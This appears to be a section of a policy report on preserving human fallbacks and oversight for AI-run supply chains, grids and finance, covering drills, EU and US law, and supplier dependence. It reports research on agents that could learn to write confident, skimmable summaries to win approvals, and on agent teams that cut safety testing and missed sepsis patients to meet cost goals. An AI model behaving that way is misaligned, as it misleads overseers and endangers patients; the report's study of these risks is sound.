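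Predictable exercises have misled airlines about their pilots' skills. A 2013 NASA study, cited in an audit of the FAA, tested pilots on emergencies both as scripted in typical training and in less predictable conditions. The skills they had practised didn't necessarily carry over. In its 2022 guidance, the FAA similarly warns that many hand-flown exercises are so familiar that they may not measure real skill.

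A company can start with an announced exercise at one depot, then hold longer, unannounced ones at several depots. Grid operators can't black out a country to practise restarting the grid, so they rely mostly on simulators. These can leave out the rare fault that matters most, and they don't reproduce the fatigue and surprise of a real emergency.

### Making the emergency smaller

An organisation can also reduce what it would need from people in an emergency. For example, it can limit what an agent may order or switch, as the spending cap did in the Beer Game, so that the agent's mistakes stay small enough for people to repair.

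Such limits are safest when they don't depend on the AI. Sharma and Pursiainen point to international technical guidance on surrounding AI-controlled equipment with safety functions that contain no AI. A waterworks, for example, could install a dosing pump that is too small to add a dangerous amount of chlorine, whatever dose the software sets. But the town may one day need more chlorine than the limit allows, so somebody has to know how to raise it.

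A fallback can also provide a simpler service than the AI. While the retailer with ten days of stock assembled its human buyers, it could use a spreadsheet to reorder whatever it had sold the day before. A similar rule mostly kept orders steady in Amar's supply-chain game. The retailer would order badly before a holiday, but most of its shelves would probably stay full.

Stores are better suited to short outages, and spare staff to long ones. If an outage lasted 20 days instead of ten, the extra stores the distributor needs would rise from 420 units to 1,020, but the extra deliveries its staff must make by hand would rise only from 42 units a day to 51. Some things, such as fresh food, don't store well at all.

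A second AI system from another supplier could take over faster than people could, if it doesn't fail at the same time. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that agents built on similar models can share weaknesses and reinforce one another's errors instead of catching them.

If two systems each miss 10% of errors, 1% of errors get past both when their misses are unrelated, but 5% do when the second system misses half of what the first one misses. An organisation can estimate how many errors would get past both by giving them the same planted errors. It also has to send the second system some real work, or it may not find out until an outage that the system was never connected to the order book.

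Keeping records is probably the cheapest measure. Every night, a company can save its open orders, supplier contacts and stock locations to a computer that doesn't depend on the AI. The records should include goods in transit, because people who take over ordering tend to forget them. Somebody has to test the records by doing a day's work from them, since the people who wrote them may have left out whatever seemed obvious.

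### Does supervising AI keep people in practice?

A company whose staff supervise the AI every day may still need to run exercises. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that people get worse at supervising AI by doing it.

An AI agent produces plans and actions faster than a person can read them, and keeps asking for permission to continue. People stop paying close attention to what they approve and, like the operators of the automated plants Bainbridge described, lose their knowledge of the work. Developers may then make the problem worse by treating approvals as a sign of success and training the agent to get more of them, which could teach it to write confident summaries that are easy to skim.

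Mitchell and colleagues propose that agents should need approval only for decisions that require human judgement, and that people should review related actions together instead of one at a time. Employers should schedule breaks, rotate staff between assisted and unassisted work, and avoid appointing reviewers who benefit from approving the agent's work. They should also plant errors in the agent's output to test reviewers. A reviewer who misses them may need a rest or more training.

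Another proposal is for people to record their own decision before they see the AI's. Doing this for every order would defeat the purpose of having the AI, but a company could do it for a random 1%. Its purchasing staff would get regular practice, and the company would have an up-to-date record of human decisions to compare with the software's.

Mitchell and colleagues draw these remedies from research on automation and human attention, but don't test them together on people supervising AI agents. They acknowledge that users may dislike systems that discourage overreliance. They also warn that measuring how carefully people review is a form of workplace surveillance, which managers could misuse to rate performance. Reviewers might then learn to look careful, for example by waiting a minute before clicking "approve".

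Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for people to evaluate, whereas an agent takes a series of actions that people have to follow as they happen. This is a good reason to expect supervision to be harder, but it doesn't show that the decline lasts. If the doctors in the colonoscopy studies had mainly changed their habits, supervisors too might recover quickly once they went back to unassisted work.

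### Who is responsible in a team of AI agents?

Organisations may also try to save their staff work by having AI agents check one another. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams running on the same model. In one task, the agents wrote software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In the team, a manager agent divided the work among eight programmer agents.

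The researchers gave the agents two goals that couldn't both be met. The software had to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 patients in the test, 28 had sepsis, so the software had to catch at least 27 of them. Treating those 27 and discharging everyone else would cost an average of $1,445 per patient, which is over the limit.

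Teams of agents favoured savings more than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower when a team wrote the software than when a single agent did. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A company therefore can't predict how a team will behave from the model's overall ability or from its results on another task.

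Having agents review one another's work didn't reliably help, even with instructions to look for safety problems. A group chat helped somewhat with two of the models. Naming one programmer as safety lead, with permission to change any part of the software, worked better. Across all five models, it raised the share of sepsis cases caught by about 26 percentage points over an ordinary team. Adding a written safety specification from the manager raised the gain to about 32 points, and this combination was the most reliable.

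The main reason seems to be diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished software on real data, to notice that it was missing patients, or to fix it when they did notice. These three differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap between teams and single agents in the sepsis task, but much less of the gap in the news task.

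Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, and their "safer" teams also spent more because they caught more sepsis and so treated more patients. An AI safety lead isn't a human fallback, but it gives a human supervisor one agent to question and one document to read instead of nine sets of messages.

People are less likely to act when they share responsibility with others, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. A company would therefore be wise to name one person to look after its human fallback. That person would need the authority to schedule an exercise even when the warehouse is busy.

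### When the work outgrows the people

A company can do all of this and still lose its fallback by growing. Suppose the distributor's AI lets it triple its deliveries to 300 units a day, and it triples its stores to 540 units. Even if its staff pass every test of skill, there are still too few of them to deliver more than 40 units a day by hand. Ten days without the AI would leave customers 2,060 units short, nearly five times the original shortfall of 420.

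This may be tolerable if the most important customers don't need more than before. If the distributor rationed its stores over the ten days, it could supply 94 units a day, which still covers the 50 that hospitals need. It makes sense to plan a fallback around essential needs and to decide in advance who gets supplies first. Protecting the hospitals also costs less relative to the company's income, because their share of the business has shrunk.

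Some systems can't run at a third of their normal output. If a power grid stayed stable only because AI adjusted it every few milliseconds, trained operators couldn't take over that task, however many there were. The fallback would have to be other automatic equipment with fixed settings. People would choose those settings and practise restarting the grid. If no such equipment could keep the grid stable, the organisation would have to decide before building it that way whether to accept depending on AI. Refusing could mean giving up cheaper power, while a competitor might accept the dependence.

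## Which laws and institutions could keep these systems under human direction?

An organisation that pays for a human fallback may lose business to one that doesn't, unless the law requires both to have one. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is the broadest attempt to require human control of AI by law, but its main rules on human control won't apply for another year.

### What the EU requires of overseers

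The EU AI Act's oversight rules cover "high-risk" uses of AI, including some in critical infrastructure. Article 14 requires the companies that supply these systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. According to *Article 14*, the European Commission's online edition of the text, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it goes wrong and interpret its output. They must also be able to override the system or halt it "in a safe state" with a stop button or similar control. The supplier has to help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily.

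Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority" (European Commission, *Article 26*). They must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and stop using it if they have reason to think it endangers health, safety or people's rights.

Gan and Gan point out that neither article specifies how overseers stay competent once AI does the routine work, or how anyone would verify that they could cope while part of the system was down. Suppose that in 2028 a utility appoints an engineer with 20 years of experience to oversee its AI. By 2038 the engineer has spent ten years watching the AI make the decisions. A regulator could argue that the engineer no longer has the necessary competence, but the two articles set no test of that competence and no minimum amount of recent practice, which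 reactor operators and airline pilots must have.

The duty to stop using a dangerous system has a similar gap. If a waterworks' software starts adding too much chlorine, the waterworks may have to switch it off, but Article 26 doesn't require that anyone there be able to set the dose by hand.

In July 2026 the EU also weakened a more general duty to train staff. Organisations previously had to ensure that employees who worked with AI understood it well enough. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) requires them only to "take measures to support" that understanding, not to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

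The same regulation postponed Articles 14 and 26. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to a list of uses that includes critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices.

Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The exemption covers every copy of the same model. If a supplier sells one copy of a control system in November 2027, a private utility can buy another in 2032 and that copy will also be exempt, provided the design hasn't changed significantly. Few AI products stay the same for that long, so how long the exemption lasts in practice will depend largely on which changes regulators treat as significant.

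### When is software a safety component?

The EU AI Act classifies AI in critical infrastructure as high-risk only if it is a "safety component" in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu. That list leaves out freight brokers, warehouses and farms. The Act also exempts AI that companies or universities develop and use solely for scientific research.

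A separate EU regulation on machinery covers warehouse robots and farm machines. By August 2028, new rules in that regulation must match several parts of the AI Act, including Article 14 but not Article 26. A manufacturer would therefore have to design a high-risk robot for human oversight, but the AI Act wouldn't require the robot's owner to appoint a competent overseer.

Many AI tools on the power grid would also fall outside the high-risk rules. The Commission published draft guidelines in May 2026 and planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year, according to EU AI Regulation Decoded. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, explains that under the draft, the rules for critical infrastructure apply only to operators that a government has designated as critical. The same software could therefore be high-risk at a large utility but exempt at a small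 one. The draft also excludes software that only improves efficiency or cuts costs.

The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* gives the example of AI that forecasts imbalances between electricity supply and demand, for instance every 15 minutes. The Commission accepts that a faulty forecast could affect the grid's stability, but it doesn't class the software as high-risk because it sees no direct link to harm. It also excludes AI that warns a control room of a coming outage, because operators have other safeguards and make the decision themselves.

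That reasoning holds only while operators can manage without the software. If they start to rely on its warnings and the utility drops the other safeguards, a failure becomes more dangerous even though the software hasn't changed. The July amendment may help, because it treats AI as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety. But the exemption for older systems ends only when their design changes, so a private utility could lay off all its forecasters and keep the exemption.

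### Exit plans for banks

Another EU law, *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022), known as DORA, deals with dependence more directly, though only in finance. Since January 2025, it has required financial firms to have an exit strategy for any outside technology service that supports a critical or important function, for example in case the supplier fails (text on Springlex, 2022). According to a compliance template from Orbiq, the firm must identify alternatives, test the plan sufficiently, review it periodically and be able to leave the supplier without disrupting its business or harming its clients. Its contract must also include a transition period in which the old supplier keeps the service running.

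A transition period can prevent large losses. The distributor that would fall 420 units short during a ten-day switch would lose nothing if its old supplier had to keep the AI running for those ten days. But this wouldn't help if the supplier had collapsed or a government had ordered it to stop, as the US government did with Anthropic's newest models in June 2026.

DORA sets no single deadline for leaving a supplier. In practice, a firm must be able to move before the interruption becomes intolerable, and many can't show that they would, according to RegTech Analyst's *How DORA redefines ICT exit planning for financial firms*. Their lawyers often finish early and leave the operations staff with an unworkable timetable. The firm then has formal authority to leave its supplier but little effective control.

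The law also helps regulators find shared weak points. Financial firms must keep registers of their technology contracts, and supervisors used those registers to identify the suppliers that matter most to the whole industry, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA* reports that the first list had 19 companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft.

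However, a bank can meet these requirements by planning to switch to another AI supplier, which leaves it just as dependent on AI. To protect human control, an exit plan would also have to cover running the essential part of the service without AI.

Freight companies could copy the registers and transition periods fairly easily, but unlike banks, few have a regulator that can inspect their plans and demand better ones. Brokers also compete on price, often across borders, so a rule would have to cover everyone who arranges freight in a country, wherever they are based.

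Grid operators already have strong regulators, and most are monopolies that can pass the cost of an exit plan on to customers without losing them to a rival. A separate EU law on critical infrastructure requires operators to plan for continuity and alternative supply chains. But a transition period doesn't help if the AI running the grid fails within a second, so a grid's exit plan would also have to include automatic backup equipment.

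An exit plan for research would mostly need to preserve records and researchers' skills. Funders could require laboratories to keep their data and methods in a form that is usable without a particular company's model. They could also pay to train some researchers to design experiments without AI. A university has little reason to offer this training on its own if students elsewhere publish more by using AI for everything.

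### American laws for AI developers

California, New York and Illinois regulate the companies that build the most powerful models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires these developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue 72 hours to report, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A similar Illinois law takes effect at the same time and is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

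These laws may make the models safer, but they govern developers much more than the businesses that come to depend on the models. A developer could comply fully even if none of its customers could operate for a day without its model.

### Can an overseer make things worse?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee algorithms. He concluded that people can't reliably do what these policies expect of them, such as noticing when an algorithm is wrong. He also argued that the policies can do harm by making faulty or controversial algorithms look legitimate. Officials can answer critics by pointing to the person assigned to oversee the algorithm, who may then take the blame even though nobody could have overseen it.

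Suppose a utility wants AI to choose which districts lose power in a shortage. Residents object, so the utility promises that an operator will approve each cut. If the operator has ten seconds to decide, the AI is still making the choice, but the residents may stop objecting. A specialist quoted in *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, similarly complained that too many people see human oversight as "a panacea".

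Green would require a government agency to show in advance that an algorithm is suitable for the job, and to provide evidence that people can oversee it as the agency proposes. The public would then get to review and approve the plan.

Defenders of the AI Act can reply that it goes further than the policies Green criticised, since it names automation bias and requires suppliers to design for oversight. But *Automation bias in the AI Act* (2025) finds that the Act focuses on suppliers and so doesn't adequately address how a system's design and the setting where it is used cause the bias. The paper also identifies difficulties in enforcing a duty to make people aware of a bias.

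In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023), the legal scholar Johann Laux proposes designing institutions on the assumption that overseers may be incompetent or have bad incentives. For example, overseers could decide in groups and serve limited terms. These measures could help with decisions that take days, but a committee can't react to a falling grid frequency any faster than one person can.

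When governments would use algorithms anyway, an imperfect overseer is sometimes better than none, but having one isn't a reason to approve the system. Green's demand for evidence would be fairly easy to apply to infrastructure. A regulator could ask an operator to plant errors in the AI's output and to run part of the service without the AI, and could refuse to count human oversight as a safeguard if the staff failed these tests. Public approval is harder to require of private companies, because a freight broker that needed it for every new tool would soon lose customers to brokers elsewhere.

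### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Even a law that guaranteed human control would not settle which humans have it. Anthropic asked the US government for assurances that it wouldn't use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

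In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. But on 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one, accepting the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

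The government's worry about dependence is reasonable. An army that had built its planning around a model would be vulnerable if the supplier could change or restrict it during a war. Voters can also remove a government, but they have no say over who runs Anthropic.

A company can have good reasons not to let customers use its product to choose whom to kill or to watch a whole population. People under surveillance may not know about it, so they can't easily object. A supplier that refuses may be one of the few checks on the government, but that check is weak if the government can punish the supplier for refusing.

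The Pentagon and Anthropic both want people to control AI, but they disagree about which people. A legislature could settle part of the dispute by deciding which military and surveillance uses are legal, so that neither a company nor a ministry sets the limits alone. The Pentagon could also depend less on Anthropic by keeping a second supplier, and Anthropic could then refuse without leaving the armed forces with no supplier.

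### Measuring who could take over

Kulveit and colleagues wrote in 2025 that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping gradual disempowerment. They called for attempts to estimate how far it has gone. With such estimates, governments would at least know when to act.

The share of national income that goes to workers is one available measure of how much an economy depends on people. In the United States it has stayed at around 60% for over a century, so a long fall would suggest that the economy depended on them less. But the share might not reflect the loss of a crucial skill. For example, a country's food planners earn so little of its income that they could all retire without visibly changing the figure.

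For an AI-run system, it would be more useful to measure how much its staff could deliver by hand, how long the system would take to replace and how long stocks would last. Industry regulators would have to make all companies run the same tests and report the results, because companies have little reason to volunteer them. A distributor that admits it could deliver only 10 of its usual 100 units by hand may lose customers to a rival that never ran the test.

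### Who should own the system?

Governments could own the most important AI systems, or users could own them jointly. Banks already share ownership of SWIFT, the cooperative that carries payment messages between them. Owners can change a system's purpose without having to persuade a supplier.

Public ownership would be easiest where there is little competition, as with a power grid. A publicly owned freight system would have to match the prices and service of private ones, or its customers would leave. If the government forced them to stay, it would have to keep paying for improvements even when voters preferred to spend the money on something else.

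Ownership also gives people formal authority, but not necessarily effective control. A city that owns its waterworks but has dismissed its crews is as dependent as one that rents the service. And public ownership gives governments more power, which citizens may regret if their government turns against them.

### Decisions only people may make

Legislatures could reserve certain decisions for people. Sharma and Pursiainen note that the EU's AI Act doesn't prohibit fully automated operation, so the EU would need new rules to do this widely. The Act already has a narrow rule of this kind for AI that identifies people remotely from their face or other physical features. Two competent people generally have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though there are exceptions for the police and border control.

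The cost depends on how many decisions the law reserves for people. If people at C.H. Robinson had to spend a minute approving each of its roughly 37 million yearly shipments, the company would need about 617,000 hours of work, or more than 300 full-time employees. If they spent half an hour reviewing only the one shipment in a thousand that could do the most harm, about ten employees would be enough, and a rival in a country without the rule would save little.

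Requiring people to set a system's goals would slow it even less, because they can decide months in advance which customers lose power first in a shortage, or how heavily a late delivery of insulin should count. A company that let AI make these choices would gain little speed, so it would have less competitive reason to resist this rule than one requiring people to approve everyday decisions. But the people who set the goals need to know the system well enough to foresee how it will act on them.

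### Requiring a second supplier

Regulators or large customers could require critical services to have a second AI supplier ready. The main obstacle is price, since a customer usually gets a better deal by giving all its business to one company. Suppliers also won't keep expensive computers idle for emergencies unless someone pays them to.

Electricity companies have solved a similar problem by sharing the cost. Grid operators in continental Europe jointly keep about 3,000 MW of fast reserve, so no country has to prepare for the largest failures alone. Similarly, governments could charge every business customer a small fee to pay for spare AI capacity.

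Rival suppliers might not need much spare capacity. In the example where a supplier with 40% of the market stopped operating, its rivals could take over 30% of its work. That would be enough if regulators had already decided which 30% was essential and customers had tested switching to them. Otherwise, the spare capacity might go to whoever paid the most. A second supplier would not preserve human skill, so this works best alongside a requirement to test what staff can do unaided.

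### Rules across borders

On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). Guterres's term ends in December, so his successor will have to pursue the framework. Governments would have to agree to it and then enforce it against their own companies. Governments with the strongest AI industries may fear losing their lead, and any government may worry that paying for human fallbacks will make its exports more expensive.

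Port inspections limit this kind of competition in shipping. Shipowners can register their ships in countries that enforce safety rules loosely, but they can't avoid the rules entirely by doing so, because ports also inspect foreign ships and can detain those that break international rules.

A group of countries could require any company that uses AI to run their ports or supply their electricity to show once a year that people can keep the essential part of the service going without it, wherever the company or its AI comes from. Inspectors could go to the port and watch the staff work with the AI switched off, which would be easier than checking how a foreign laboratory trained its model.
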